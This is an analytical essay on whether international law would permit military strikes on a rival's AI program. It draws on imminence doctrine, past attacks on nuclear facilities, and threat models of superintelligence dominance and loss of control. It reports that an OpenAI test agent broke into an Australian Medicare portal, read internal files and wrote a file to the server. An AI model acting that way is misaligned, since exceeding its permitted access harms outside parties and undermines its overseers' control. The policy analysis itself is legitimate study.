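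In 2004 a High-level Panel appointed by the UN Secretary-General tried to restore the line between imminent and non-imminent threats. It accepted that a threatened state may act if the attack is imminent, no other means would deflect it, and the response is proportionate. This standard is looser than the text of Article 51 but still strict, since the panel's example of a non-imminent threat was a state acquiring the capability to make nuclear weapons, allegedly with hostile intent. The Secretary-General endorsed the distinction the following year. Neither document makes law, but both were influential. The panel's example complicates the case for treating AI development as an imminent threat, because a large training run also gives a state a capability that others fear it will misuse.

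A different approach is to judge whether a state has reached the last window of opportunity, the last time it could still defend itself effectively. Thomas Oakley, a retired American military lawyer, defends a version of this in the Lieber Institute's *Through the Looking Glass, Again* (2026). He argues that Webster's real test was necessity and that imminence is only one factor in it. On his account, a state may act if its adversary threatens or commits an armed attack or something tantamount to one, if alternatives have failed or are impracticable, and if competent intelligence shows that force is needed now. He is especially concerned with an adversary that is building up to "strategic immunity", after which it would be too dangerous to attack.

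Immunity of that kind is almost exactly what Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang fear from a monopoly on superintelligence, so Oakley's argument is probably the most useful one available to a government that wants to strike. But it has a large gap, because, as Lubell asks, is the last window supposed to precede a planned attack, the completion of a weapon, or just the point at which the weapon becomes too hard to destroy? Only a planned attack resembles traditional self-defense. Israel used a similar last-window argument to defend bombing an Iraqi reactor in 1981, and the Security Council condemned the bombing.

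Lubell also objects that the further off an attack is, the less anyone can claim to know that force is needed to stop it. Even an attack expected tomorrow might not happen, but three years leaves more time for a government to fall, states to sign a treaty or a project to fail.

He does allow the gravity of a threat to affect how certain a government must be. In his illustration, a state that would normally act only when it was 95 percent certain of an attack might act at 80 percent if the attack involved weapons of mass destruction. If *F* is the harm from a mistaken strike, *M* is the harm from failing to stop a real attack, and no other harms count, then striking minimizes expected harm when the probability of an attack is greater than *F*/(*F* + *M*). A threshold of 95 percent therefore treats a mistaken strike as nineteen times as bad as a missed attack, and a threshold of 80 percent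 treats it as four times as bad.

Those are cautious thresholds. Someone who thinks a rival's superintelligence could kill everyone will set *M* very high. If *M* is a thousand times *F*, the threshold drops to about 0.1 percent, which almost any suspicion would meet. Lubell avoids this result by applying the calculation only to a specific, identifiable attack. A graver threat lets a government act with less certainty that such an attack is coming, but the government must still identify the attack.

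The Bethlehem principles of 2012 fold most of these ideas into a list. Daniel Bethlehem, a former chief legal adviser to the British Foreign Office, proposed judging imminence by all the circumstances, including:

- the nature and immediacy of the threat;
- the probability of an attack;
- whether the attack would belong to a continuing pattern of armed activity;
- its likely scale and the harm it would do;
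- whether the defender is likely to have another chance to act effectively with less harm to bystanders.

Bethlehem was writing about attacks by terrorist groups, where a government may know that a group keeps trying to kill people without knowing when it will try next. Britain made a similar claim in 2015, after one of its drones killed Reyaad Khan, a British citizen in Syria. It told the Security Council that Khan had been planning and directing imminent attacks. The United States, Britain and Australia have since adopted Bethlehem's factors. O'Meara doubts that three states are enough to change international law, and other lawyers complain that nobody knows how to weigh the factors against each other.

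It is also unclear whether the factors apply between states, though some people already use them that way. An article in *JUSTICE*, a legal magazine, cited Bethlehem in arguing that a nuclear threat from Iran was imminent. A government with a fixed view of its rival could probably use the factors to reach whatever conclusion it wanted.

### From data center to deployment

Suppose a rival state builds a very large data center. A year later it starts a training run there, the months of computation that produce a new AI model. It then begins an intelligence recursion by handing its AI research over to the model, and finally it deploys the result. The rival is unfriendly but at peace. The defending state knows the engineering very well, but knows nothing about what the rival's leaders would do with a superintelligence.

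| Test | Data center | Training run | Recursion | Deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caroline formula | Not met | Not met | Not met | Met if the rival is about to attack with the system |
| Walzer's sufficient threat | Not met | Not met | Met only if the rival has shown that it means harm | Met if the rival is preparing to use the system against others |
| US strategy of 2002 | Arguable | Arguable | Probably met | Met if the rival is hostile |
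| UN High-level Panel | Not met | Not met | Not met | Met if an attack is imminent and nothing else would stop it |
| Last window of opportunity | Met only if later action would be impossible | Arguable near the end of the run | Probably met, if no specific attack is required | The window may already have closed |
| Bethlehem factors | Not met | Very unlikely | Arguable | Met if an attack is likely and near |

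American and Chinese companies routinely build large data centers and carry out large training runs. Any imminence test that these activities satisfied would let each country bomb the other today. Yudkowsky's proposed air strike on a forbidden data center comes at the first stage, where only the loosest tests would permit it. He could answer that a government defying the moratorium has ignored a public warning, which helps to show that force is necessary but does not make an attack imminent.

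The end of a training run is more plausibly a last window for preventive force. A trained model is a file, and once its owner has copied it elsewhere, destroying the data center no longer destroys the model. A government that waits may therefore lose its chance to remove the danger. But this is true of every large model, including harmless ones, so justifying an attack on these grounds also requires evidence about what the particular model can do.

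Hendrycks and his co-authors concentrate on the recursion stage. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) expect powerful states to see a rival with sole access to superintelligence as an "imminent threat" to their existence. States may well see it that way, but the legal tests require an imminent attack, whereas a recursion makes a capability imminent. Gary Corn and Eric Jensen, in the Lieber Institute's *Attacking Big Data*, think it extremely unlikely that Chinese AI development would count as an imminent armed attack. Hendrycks and Khoja sidestep this difficulty by arguing that a bid for dominance can itself be an act of war.

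Their timetable is also a problem. They answer MIRI's objection that a recursion might go too fast for anyone to respond by saying that most projections run from months to years. That would give rivals time to disrupt the recursion, but also time to protest, negotiate and demand inspections, so rivals would struggle to show at the start that force was the only means left. If MIRI is right, the case for an urgent attack is stronger, but the attack would probably have to come before the recursion began, when the evidence would be poorer.

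Deployment alone does little to show whether an armed attack is imminent, because a government might use a superintelligence to design medicines or run its railways. If the government is about to use the system to disable another country's nuclear forces, all the tests are met, but by then the victim may have no effective defense. This is the best argument for loosening the imminence requirement, because a right of self-defense is worth very little if it begins only when defense has become impossible.

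Governments mostly rejected a similar argument about nuclear weapons. Other nuclear powers can deter a nuclear-armed rival, but deterrence would no longer be enough if superintelligence made its owner immune to retaliation within weeks. Stokes is less certain that the winner of an AI race would dominate. The argument for relaxing the law therefore depends on a forecast about a technology that nobody has built yet, and a government would be making that forecast about its own rival.

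### When nobody intends the harm

In another version of the example, the rival's leaders want nothing from their neighbors, but their engineers are about to start recursive self-improvement that they may not be able to control. If they lose control, people everywhere could die.

The case for force becomes weaker under the strict tests. Webster's formula and the High-level Panel both concern self-defense against an attack, but the danger here is an accident, and nobody is planning an attack. Walzer's test is not met because there is no intent to injure. The American strategy of 2002 was about adversaries and their objectives, and Bethlehem's factors help to decide whether an armed attack is imminent, so neither fits an accident. An uncontrolled system that began to wreck another country's power grid might count as carrying out an armed attack, if lawyers could attribute its acts to the state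 that built it.

The last window of opportunity is the exception. If an escaped system could never be recaptured, the last chance to stop it would come before anyone lost control of it, even if the builder meant well. But applying the standard to this case would mean dropping the requirement of an attack, and it would then no longer be a test of self-defense.

A better legal comparison is a 1997 case in which the International Court of Justice considered whether environmental dangers had excused Hungary from a treaty to build dams on the Danube with Czechoslovakia. The Court said that a peril far in the future could count as imminent if it was still no less "certain and inevitable". Lubell suggests that the Court could accept this looser meaning because the case did not involve force, and because scientific standards could be applied to an environmental threat, whereas an enemy's future intentions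 have to be guessed.

An AI accident is more like the dams in the Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros case than like an invasion. It depends on how the system will behave, which engineers can at least investigate. If they could show that a particular run of recursive self-improvement was certain to end in disaster, it would hardly matter how far off the disaster was. Yudkowsky and Soares think it is already clear that such a process would almost certainly end that way, but many AI researchers disagree, and the International Court of Justice rejected Hungary's plea of necessity because the dangers were too uncertain.

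Hungary had relied on a plea of necessity, which can excuse a state for breaking an obligation in order to avert a grave peril. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, thinks the *Caroline* affair really involved such a plea too. That is little help to a would-be attacker today, because the Commission noted that the law on force had a quite different basis in 1837, and its own rules do not let necessity excuse a breach of the most fundamental norms, which it says include the ban on aggression.

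When the danger is an accident, there are also more alternatives to force. Neither the engineers nor their neighbors want the system to escape control, so a warning backed by good evidence might persuade the engineers. Webster thought Britain should have tried "admonition or remonstrance" even with the crew of a ship supplying its enemies. A government worried about an accident has more reason to try a warning, and would find it harder to justify not having done so.

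### Whether imminence matters in itself

Suppose a kidnapper tells his captive he will kill her on Friday. On Tuesday he falls asleep, and she knows she will have no other chance to escape. Most people would say she may use force then if she needs it to get out, even though the killing is three days away. Cases like this suggest that imminence matters only because it usually shows that force is necessary, and that it is not required when other evidence shows the same thing.

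O'Meara reaches a similar view by looking at how states behave. He argues that when states judge imminence by an attack's probability and scale and by the chance of acting later, they are in effect asking whether force is the only reasonable means left. Oakley agrees, and adds that an imminent attack can be too minor to need force in response. Lubell prefers to keep imminence as a separate requirement alongside necessity and proportionality. He thinks the idea of anticipatory self-defense developed around imminent attacks, and that anyone who wants to abandon the requirement should do so openly and find another safeguard.

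One argument for his position concerns the people attacked. Suppose a perfect forecast showed that a rival would attack in three years and that only a strike today could prevent it. If imminence matters only as evidence, the forecast replaces it and the strike is justified. Yet the people it killed, unlike the kidnapper, might not have decided to harm anyone yet, and some might never have taken part. Anyone troubled by this probably thinks that people should have the chance to decide against a wrong before others kill them for it.

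The more practical argument is that no such forecast exists. A frightened government judges necessity in its own favor, often from secret intelligence. Other governments can see and check troops massing at a border. They can also see a large data center, but from outside they may be unable to tell whether its machines are running recursive self-improvement or answering customers' questions. The attacker would be asking the world to trust stolen documents and analysts' guesses. When Uganda claimed self-defense in the 2005 case, the International Court rejected much of its evidence, including unsigned, unauthenticated internal documents.

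Even so, treating imminence as mere evidence would help the case for a strike less than its supporters might hope. O'Meara is willing to absorb imminence into necessity, but still requires a "positively identified future armed attack" and excludes force against latent threats, however grave. The captive's case meets that standard because her kidnapper has told her what he will do. A government watching a rival's recursive self-improvement knows that the rival may soon be able to do terrible things, but it cannot identify the attack it claims to be preventing unless it also has evidence that the rival has chosen to do one of them.

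## What attacks on nuclear facilities show

Attacks on nuclear facilities are the nearest precedent for preventive force against an AI program, because the governments behind them also had to guess what a rival would do with a dangerous technology. During the Second World War, the Allies repeatedly attacked a plant in occupied Norway that they thought Germany needed for an atomic bomb. Since 1980, states have bombed or sabotaged nuclear facilities in Iraq, Iran and Syria.

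A nuclear bomb needs either plutonium, which a reactor can produce, or highly enriched uranium, which countries now usually make in centrifuges. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire any and let inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check their nuclear material. Attackers have hit both countries that were complying with these checks, known as safeguards, and countries that were evading them.

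### Osirak, 1981

In 1975 Iraq agreed to buy a research reactor, later known as Osirak, from France. Iraq belonged to the NPT and said the reactor was for peaceful research, but in September of that year Saddam Hussein, then vice president, publicly called the purchase the first real step toward an Arab atomic weapon. On June 7, 1981, eight Israeli aircraft destroyed the reactor before it started operating. Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* reports that the raid killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian.

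Israel claimed self-defense under Article 51, though it had not identified any attack that Iraq was planning. Its prime minister, Menachem Begin, argued that the reactor would soon be running and that this was the last chance to bomb it without spreading radiation over Baghdad.

Other governments rejected the claim. Twelve days after the raid, all fifteen members of the UN Security Council, including the United States, voted for *Resolution 487* (1981), which strongly condemned the raid as a "clear violation of the Charter". The resolution noted that Iraq had accepted safeguards on all its nuclear activities, whereas Israel had never joined the NPT. It also recognized Iraq's right to develop nuclear technology for peaceful purposes and said Iraq was entitled to redress, but it imposed no penalty on Israel. The United States briefly withheld four fighter aircraft from Israel, then warned that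 it would reconsider its own role in any UN body that expelled Israel.

Many American officials later came to see Israel's raid on the Osiraq reactor as a success, because Iraq had no bomb when it went to war over Kuwait. Dick Cheney, the defense secretary during that war, thanked the Israeli pilots for making his job easier. Dan Reiter, in *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq* (2005), tested this belief against accounts by four Iraqi nuclear scientists and against other records. He asked how much plutonium the reactor could have made, whether inspectors would have noticed, and what Iraq did after the raid.

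Estimates of the reactor's output varied widely. The most advanced bomb designs need about 5 kilograms of plutonium, and Iraq may not have been able to build a bomb with so little.

| Source of the estimate | Plutonium per year | Time to make 5 kg |
|---|---|---|
| CIA | 1 kg | 5 years |
| Iraqi program | 2 kg | 2.5 years |
| France | 4 kg | 15 months |
| Israel | 8 kg | 7 to 8 months |

Israel's estimate was eight times the CIA's, but it had some basis. The CIA thought a different method might yield 10 kilograms of plutonium a year, though it also thought Iraq would find that method hard to hide. Reiter doubts that Iraq could have used any method to divert enough plutonium for a bomb without being noticed. French technicians were always on site, and France could have stopped supplying fuel.

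After the raid, Saddam released Iraq's leading nuclear physicist from prison and told him to build a weapon in secret. The program grew from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion, and inspectors could no longer see it. Reiter concludes that the raid did not substantially delay an Iraqi bomb and may have brought it closer.

Jeremy Tamsett had defended the opposite view, arguing that the raid forced Iraq to switch from plutonium to enriching uranium, which proved so difficult that Iraq still had no bomb in 1991. Reiter replies that Tamsett assumed the reactor could produce 25 kilograms of plutonium a year, about three times even Israel's estimate, and that Iraq was making progress with uranium. In 1990 the head of the program expected to have enough uranium for a bomb by 1993 or 1994.

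In *Revisiting Osirak* (2011), Braut-Hegghammer used new Iraqi sources and found that the raid pushed Iraq onto a slower and harder route but also set off a secret weapons program where none had existed. A decade later, Iraq was on the threshold of being able to build a bomb. But Reiter thinks Saddam had already ordered his scientists to build a weapon in 1979. His source for the order is Khidhir Hamza, a former Iraqi scientist whom several people, including a former co-author, have accused of exaggerating or lying.

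Neither study can show what Iraq would have done if Israel had left the reactor alone. Iraq was at war with Iran for most of the 1980s, so it had other reasons to want a bomb, and some of the program's growth might have happened anyway. Still, the secret program ended only because Saddam invaded Kuwait and lost the war that followed. The Modern War Institute's *Operation Opera Redux* discusses the work of the political scientist Scott Silverstone, who uses the term "preventive war paradox" for attacks that succeed as operations but leave the attacker less safe in the long run.

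### Syria, 2007

On September 6, 2007, Israel bombed a building at al-Kibar, in eastern Syria. The following April, American intelligence officials said it had been a nearly finished reactor for making plutonium, built with North Korean help. Syria belonged to the NPT but had hidden the reactor from the IAEA.

Israel offered no justification at the time. It tried to stop its journalists from reporting the raid and did not admit attacking anything in Syria for nearly a month. An American official later said Israel had considered a Syrian nuclear capability an existential threat. The Israeli prime minister, Ehud Olmert, had first asked George W. Bush to bomb the reactor. Bush refused, partly because he thought "bombing a sovereign country with no warning" would produce severe blowback, as he wrote in a memoir that Fuhrmann quotes.

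The raid provoked very little backlash. Iran, Russia and North Korea condemned it, most Arab governments kept quiet, and the Security Council did not address it when discussing nuclear proliferation the following April. Syria complained that Israel had violated its airspace and dropped munitions, but did not mention a reactor and quickly cleared the site. Mohamed ElBaradei, the head of the IAEA, criticized Israel for bombing before his inspectors could investigate, and the United States for withholding what it knew.

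The attack on Syria's reactor at al-Kibar is the clearest success among these attacks. No evidence has emerged that Syria tried to build another reactor, and the Islamic State later controlled the area around al-Kibar. But Syria had only one reactor and needed foreign help to build it, so its program was about as easy a target as a nuclear program can be.

### Stuxnet

In 2010 security researchers discovered Stuxnet, malicious software that had damaged centrifuges at Natanz, Iran's main enrichment plant. Journalists have traced it to the United States and Israel. Neither government has acknowledged the attack, so neither has had to justify it, and the Security Council has never ruled on it.

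Stuxnet probably disabled about 1,000 of the roughly 9,000 centrifuges at Natanz without killing anyone. Iran replaced them and kept enriching uranium. Under its 2015 agreement with the United States and five other powers, Iran removed about two thirds of its installed centrifuges and cut its stock of enriched uranium by about 98 percent. The United States left the agreement in 2018, and Iran then began to exceed its limits. Stuxnet could not have achieved reductions that large by itself, though supporters of sabotage can fairly say that it gave diplomacy more time.

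### Iran, 2025 and 2026

On June 13, 2025, Israel began a twelve-day bombing campaign against Iran. The United States joined on June 22 and bombed the nuclear sites at Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan. Israel described Iran's nuclear program as an existential and imminent threat. The United States told the Security Council that it had acted in collective self-defense, meaning defense of an ally, and had aimed to destroy Iran's capacity to enrich uranium.

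Other states disagreed about the campaign much more than they had about Osirak. The G7 countries affirmed Israel's right to defend itself. The BRICS countries, which include Brazil, Russia, India and China, condemned the strikes as a violation of international law. The Security Council met but did not condemn anyone.

*West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the strikes on Iran destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants known to be operating. President Trump declared the country's main nuclear sites obliterated. But Iran has never told the IAEA what happened to its highly enriched uranium, some of which was close to weapons grade.

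Iran had told the IAEA about another enrichment plant, at Isfahan, the day before the bombing began. Inspectors planned to visit it on June 13, but the bombing prevented the visit. According to Mediafax's *Mister în jurul unei instalații nucleare din Iran*, the IAEA still did not know in November 2026 exactly where the plant was or whether it contained nuclear material.

The strikes did not settle the dispute for long. In early 2026 the United States accused Iran of building up its nuclear and missile programs to threaten America and its allies. On February 28, while the two governments were negotiating over the nuclear program, the United States and Israel attacked again on a much larger scale. They killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz, a major route for the world's oil.

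A ceasefire began on April 8, and in June the United States and Iran signed a 14-point memorandum on ending the war. Iran pledged not to build a nuclear weapon. The head of the IAEA said this pledge would need "very strong" verification, according to Al-Monitor's *UN says Iran nuclear pledge needs 'very strong' verification* (2026), and he expected his inspectors to return, according to Reuters' *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026). Fighting resumed on July 8, and the crisis in the strait was still going on in late November.

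IAEA inspectors have not returned to the bombed sites. Iran's atomic energy chief said they could not return until a procedure for wartime inspections was approved, according to Press TV's *Iran blocks IAEA inspections of attacked nuclear sites until new protocol established* (2026). In November the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of stonewalling and noted that the IAEA saw no technical obstacle to inspections. Murphy reports that in the preceding quarter the inspectors visited only the undamaged power plant at Bushehr.

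An American veto would have stopped the Security Council from condemning the 2026 war, although in 1981 the United States chose to vote against Israel.

In the two campaigns, Iran lost plants it had spent decades building, and that loss may be lasting. But before June 2025 inspectors knew roughly how much highly enriched uranium Iran had, and since then nobody outside Iran has been able to check. If Iran decided to build a bomb now, other governments might have less warning than they would have had before the bombing.

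### The attack on China that Washington did not make

In the early 1960s, American officials expected China to have its first nuclear weapons soon, and President Kennedy seriously considered using force to prevent this. According to Fuhrmann, the options included tactical nuclear weapons and Taiwanese saboteurs. One reason was the fear that China's ideological fervor and form of government would make it more aggressive once it had the bomb. This fear was reasonable, because Chinese and American troops had fought in Korea only ten years earlier.

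In September 1964 President Johnson and his senior advisers decided against an unprovoked strike on China's nuclear program, partly because officials thought the military consequences would be too serious. China tested its first bomb the following month. Since there was no attack, no other state had to decide whether to accept a justification for one, although the United States had sounded out the Soviet Union about China's program and found no interest in joint action.

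China has never used a nuclear weapon, and an American president visited Beijing less than eight years after its first nuclear test. Kennedy's fear may still have been reasonable, since a danger can be real without leading to disaster. But if the United States had attacked China's program, the attack would have looked necessary to the people who ordered it, and they would never have learned that they could have lived with a Chinese bomb. After any successful preventive attack, the attacker can't observe what would have happened without it.

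### When attacks delay a program

*Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2010) covers every case between 1941 and 2000 in which a state attacked another's nuclear facilities or seriously considered it. In its statistical analysis, the main factors that made states more likely to do so were a history of violent conflict between the two states, a highly autocratic government in the target state, and differing foreign policy interests. The estimated effect of violent conflict is nearly three times its standard error. Other researchers later obtained the same figure from the original data and code, which confirms the calculation but doesn't show that the theory is correct.

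Fuhrmann and Kreps found that the prospect of retaliation or international condemnation did not deter attackers who felt sufficiently threatened. Fuhrmann's historical survey suggests that this finding is slightly too simple. Bush refused to bomb Syria partly because of the political consequences, and India held back from attacking a Pakistani enrichment plant in the 1980s partly because it expected condemnation. Fear of blame may stop some governments even if it has little effect on the overall pattern.

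In *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities*, a later summary of their research, Fuhrmann and Kreps (2012) found that some attacks had slowed the target's progress, and identified conditions that helped. Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007 had each concentrated their facilities in one place, and the attacker knew where it was. In the 1991 Gulf War, by contrast, the United States and its allies missed Iraqi nuclear sites they did not know existed. Iraq and Syria had also depended on foreign suppliers, which an attack could scare off. After the 1981 Osirak raid, France refused to help Iraq any further.

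Fuhrmann and Kreps therefore doubted that bombing Iran would work. Its facilities were spread out, some might be secret, and it had enough trained people to rebuild. The missing uranium and the unlocated plant at Isfahan support part of that warning. Fuhrmann and Kreps also thought an attack was less likely than the news coverage implied, because Israel and Iran had never fought a direct war. That had changed by June 2025, because the two countries had exchanged direct strikes in 2024.

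Braut-Hegghammer drew a similar lesson in a Belfer Center policy brief, *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure* (2011). She suggests that the effect of an attack depends on how advanced the program is. A state that has barely started may decide that rebuilding costs too much. If a state is moving toward mastery of the whole process, an attack makes the bomb more expensive but also gives the state a stronger motive to build it. A state that has already mastered the process can recover quickly and may speed up its program. She presents this as a plausible hypothesis, and there are too few cases to test it properly.

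### Whether repeated strikes have changed the law

In 1981 the Security Council unanimously condemned an attack on a nuclear facility. In 2007 it took no action after another, and in 2025 several major powers supported a campaign of such attacks. Some people would conclude that the law has changed to allow a state to destroy a hostile government's nuclear program before it produces a weapon.

The argument has a respectable legal basis, because customary international law comes from what states generally do in the belief that the law allows or requires it, and states can also reinterpret a treaty by how they apply it. States have had many chances to prohibit these attacks specifically. From 1980 to 1993 they discussed banning attacks on nuclear facilities as part of a proposed treaty on radiological weapons, but the talks failed. The Netherlands and Sweden, for example, worried that a blanket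 ban would protect secret weapons programs. Between 1984 and 1988, Iraq attacked the unfinished Iranian power plant at Bushehr at least seven times without provoking serious condemnation. Perhaps states have kept quiet because they want to keep the option of attacking such facilities themselves.

However, most of these incidents are weak evidence of a new right. Iraq bombed Bushehr during a war that had already begun, so we can learn little from the raids about when a state may start one. Israel offered no legal justification for its strike in Syria, so other states had none to accept, and even Syria hid what had happened. No state offered a legal justification for Stuxnet either. As for Iran, the BRICS countries called the 2025 strikes illegal, and the Security Council's failure to condemn them is hard to read as approval because the United States could have vetoed any resolution.

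The attackers' own arguments also count against a new rule. In its 1986 judgment in *Nicaragua v. United States*, the International Court of Justice held that a state which breaks a rule but justifies its conduct by citing an exception confirms the rule. Israel cited self-defense in 1981, and so did the United States in 2025. Both stretched the exception, but neither told the Security Council that the Charter's limits no longer applied. The United States came closer to claiming a new right in its 2002 National Security Strategy, but most other governments rejected that claim.

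The repeated strikes therefore look more like breaches of the rule than a replacement for it, although a rule that nobody enforces deters very little. If the law changes, the change will probably be narrow. The raid on Syria, which had broken its safeguards obligations, drew the most tolerant reaction, and the raid on Iraq, which inspectors had found to be complying, drew the harshest. A right based on that pattern would allow attacks on governments that cheat on the NPT, but not on a government that has broken no promise.

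### How AI programs differ as targets

No treaty bans the development of advanced AI, so a government that trains a powerful model is breaking no international promise. Its legal position is stronger than Syria's was and arguably stronger than Iraq's, because Iraq had promised never to build the weapon that Israel feared. The Security Council also insisted in 1981 that every state has the right to develop technology for peaceful purposes, which would help the government's case further. The moratorium that Yudkowsky and Soares propose would not change this for a country that refused to sign.

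There is also no AI equivalent of the IAEA. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a MIRI research agenda, Barnett and Scher (2025) argue that the world still has to build the technical, legal and institutional means to restrict dangerous AI development. Without inspectors, a government that has no dangerous AI program cannot easily prove it, and a state considering an attack has to rely on its own intelligence. Israel and the CIA disagreed widely about Osirak even though IAEA inspectors had visited the site and physicists understood how reactors work.

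An attack on an AI program could make inspections much harder to establish, even though there are none now to disrupt. Iran now refuses to let inspectors into bombed sites, and a government whose data center had just been bombed would be unlikely to show foreigners where its others were.

The IAEA's work depends on fissile material, the plutonium or enriched uranium that every nuclear bomb needs. It is scarce and hard to make, and inspectors can weigh it. Advanced AI chips are the nearest equivalent. Barnett and Scher think AI projects are probably easy to observe and sabotage now, because training a leading model takes many thousands of these chips, but they warn that this could change. The number of chips is a less reliable measure of what a program can build than the weight of plutonium, because better algorithms can reduce the number needed for a given result and nobody knows how many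 it would take to produce a superintelligence.

France's refusal to rebuild Osirak may have hurt Iraq's plutonium program as much as the bombs did. Countries that make advanced chips can similarly refuse to sell them, and the United States already restricts sales to China. A government that wanted to attack would have to explain why tighter restrictions would not be enough.

The raid on Osirak deprived almost nobody of a service they relied on. The reactor was legally a civilian facility, but it was used for research and supplied no electricity to homes. An attack on a large data center could affect many more people. Iran struck several in the Gulf in March 2026, and Dawn's *From battlefields to data centres* (2026) notes that they mainly supported civilian services such as banking and healthcare. A site used only for training would serve fewer people, but an attacker could not assume that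 a given building was used for nothing else.

Even a successful raid might not eliminate an AI model, since its owner may already have copied its weights, the numbers that training produces, to another site. Iran's missing uranium is the closest nuclear comparison, but uranium is a physical stock that Iran had to move and hide, while an AI developer can keep ten copies of the weights as easily as one. The copies would still need chips to run on, and an automated research effort would need a great many, so destroying data centers could slow that effort, though the researchers would remain, as they did in Iraq.

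If Braut-Hegghammer's hypothesis applies to AI, attacks are least likely to work against the leading programs. Unlike Syria, which had a single reactor, the United States and China have trained engineers, many large data centers and a strong commercial interest in continuing. Either government could respond to an attack by spending more and hiding its most important work. An attack would be more likely to stop a small state that depended on imported chips, but such a state is also less likely to be ahead. The one important counterargument is that a short delay could be worth more than it was in Iraq if rivals had only months to agree on safeguards before an intelligence recursion.

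Finally, the United States and China both have nuclear weapons. Iraq, Syria and Iran had none when Israel or the United States attacked their nuclear programs, and China had not yet tested a bomb when Kennedy was considering an attack on it. Fuhrmann finds that states have sometimes considered striking nuclear-armed rivals too. Some prominent Americans called for attacks on the Soviet Union in the 1950s, and the Soviet Union seriously considered bombing China's nuclear facilities in 1969, but neither country attacked. During the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq fired missiles at Dimona, the main nuclear site in Israel, which is widely believed to have nuclear weapons, but they missed by a long way.

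An American attack on China's AI program would fit the profile Fuhrmann and Kreps describe: the two countries have fought a war, China is authoritarian, and their interests conflict. But their finding that retaliation does not deter attackers comes mostly from cases in which the target could not retaliate with nuclear weapons. It gives little reason to expect that Washington or Beijing would be as willing to risk retaliation, or that the country attacked would respond as quietly as Syria did.

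## Whether sovereignty protects a state that endangers outsiders

A government whose AI program was attacked would probably reply that the program was its own business. It could cite the Security Council, which affirmed in 1981 that every state may develop technology for peaceful purposes. The attacker would answer that a program able to kill or subjugate people abroad is those people's business too. This is a good point, but much more is needed to justify killing anyone.

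### A people's right to choose its technology

The defense of sovereignty begins with self-determination, a people's right to run its own affairs. Countries make different choices about dangerous technology. France gets most of its electricity from nuclear reactors, while Austrians voted in 1978 not to open the one nuclear power plant they had built, and neither country needs the other's permission. On this view, a people may also decide to build very advanced AI to gain new medicines or higher incomes, and may decide how much risk to accept in exchange.

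Such a country has also threatened no one. It has massed no troops and made no demands, and on Walzer's account a state loses its protection by committing aggression. Its citizens therefore keep the right to resist. If foreign aircraft attacked a data center, the country's air force could justifiably shoot them down, and its allies could justifiably help.

The appeal to citizens' choice is the weakest part of this defense. Nobody has asked American voters whether a private company should build a superintelligence, and Chinese citizens have had even less say. But this lack of consent supports an attack less than it seems to, because people who resent how their government made a decision may still not want foreigners to reverse it by force, especially without consulting them.

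### What foreigners never agreed to

One reply is that consent covers only the people who give it. A village may vote to store explosives in its town hall, but the vote does not bind a neighboring village within reach of the blast. If Chinese or American engineers lost control of a superintelligence, people in Peru could die, and nobody has asked Peruvians to accept that risk. Peruvians also have a right to self-determination, so the principle supports objections to the program as well as the state's defense of it.

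This is correct, but states often expose foreigners to risks, and the foreigners rarely respond with force. In the 1920s and 1930s, fumes from a smelter at Trail, British Columbia, damaged crops and trees across the border in Washington State. An arbitration tribunal made Canada pay for the damage and ordered limits on the fumes. Austria has objected for decades to the Czech nuclear plant at Temelín, where an accident could harm Austrians, who cannot vote in Czech elections. In 2000 the two governments agreed on safety measures and an exchange of information.

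AI has now produced a case of this kind. In June 2026 OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, was testing an internal AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on its own. The agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public models, was assigned to research medical spending. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), it tried and failed to get non-public data from an Australian health institute, then broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance program. It read parts of internal program files and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no evidence that it had seen patient records, and ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that the non-public material consisted of things like aggregate statistics and file names.

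OpenAI's security team had recorded the intrusion by August 12, after reviewing billions of test and training runs. It told Australia on September 10 by emailing an address meant for public tip-offs, and nobody noticed the email until the next day. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese then conveyed his "extreme concern" to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

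In November Albanese announced that AI companies would have to report such incidents and that a new regulator could impose significant penalties. The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* adds that OpenAI and Anthropic had told the Australian parliament they would welcome a duty to report. The government is also considering a criminal offense for companies that fail to prevent serious misconduct by their systems. *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, an article reposted on HeadTopics, claims that the agent broke no existing law. That is doubtful, since the police had said only that they had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime.

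The argument from consent applies fully to the Medicare intrusion. An American company ran a test, its system did things the company had not intended, and the consequences fell on foreigners who had not consented. But the agent hurt nobody and seems to have destroyed nothing, so the incident falls far below an armed attack. Australia protested, investigated and started writing laws, roughly as one would expect from the Trail and Temelín cases.

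The case also suggests that such remedies have limits. Australia could not protest for almost three months because it did not know what had happened. Its new regulator will have some power over companies that want Australian customers, but probably none over a secret military project abroad. If the feared harm is the death of everyone, other countries cannot wait and sue afterward, because nobody would be left to compensate. A danger that large justifies demanding disclosure, inspection and limits on the most dangerous work in advance. A government that refuses reasonable demands has a weaker claim to be left alone.

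The right to demand that a state stop endangering outsiders does not by itself include a right to kill to enforce that demand. If a man keeps explosives in his cellar, his neighbor can insist that he remove them. If he refuses and nobody else will act, she may perhaps break in and remove them herself. Whether she may shoot him or his lodger depends on what each of them has done. It also matters whether the man intends to blow up her house or is merely careless.

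### Whether a bid for dominance is an act of war

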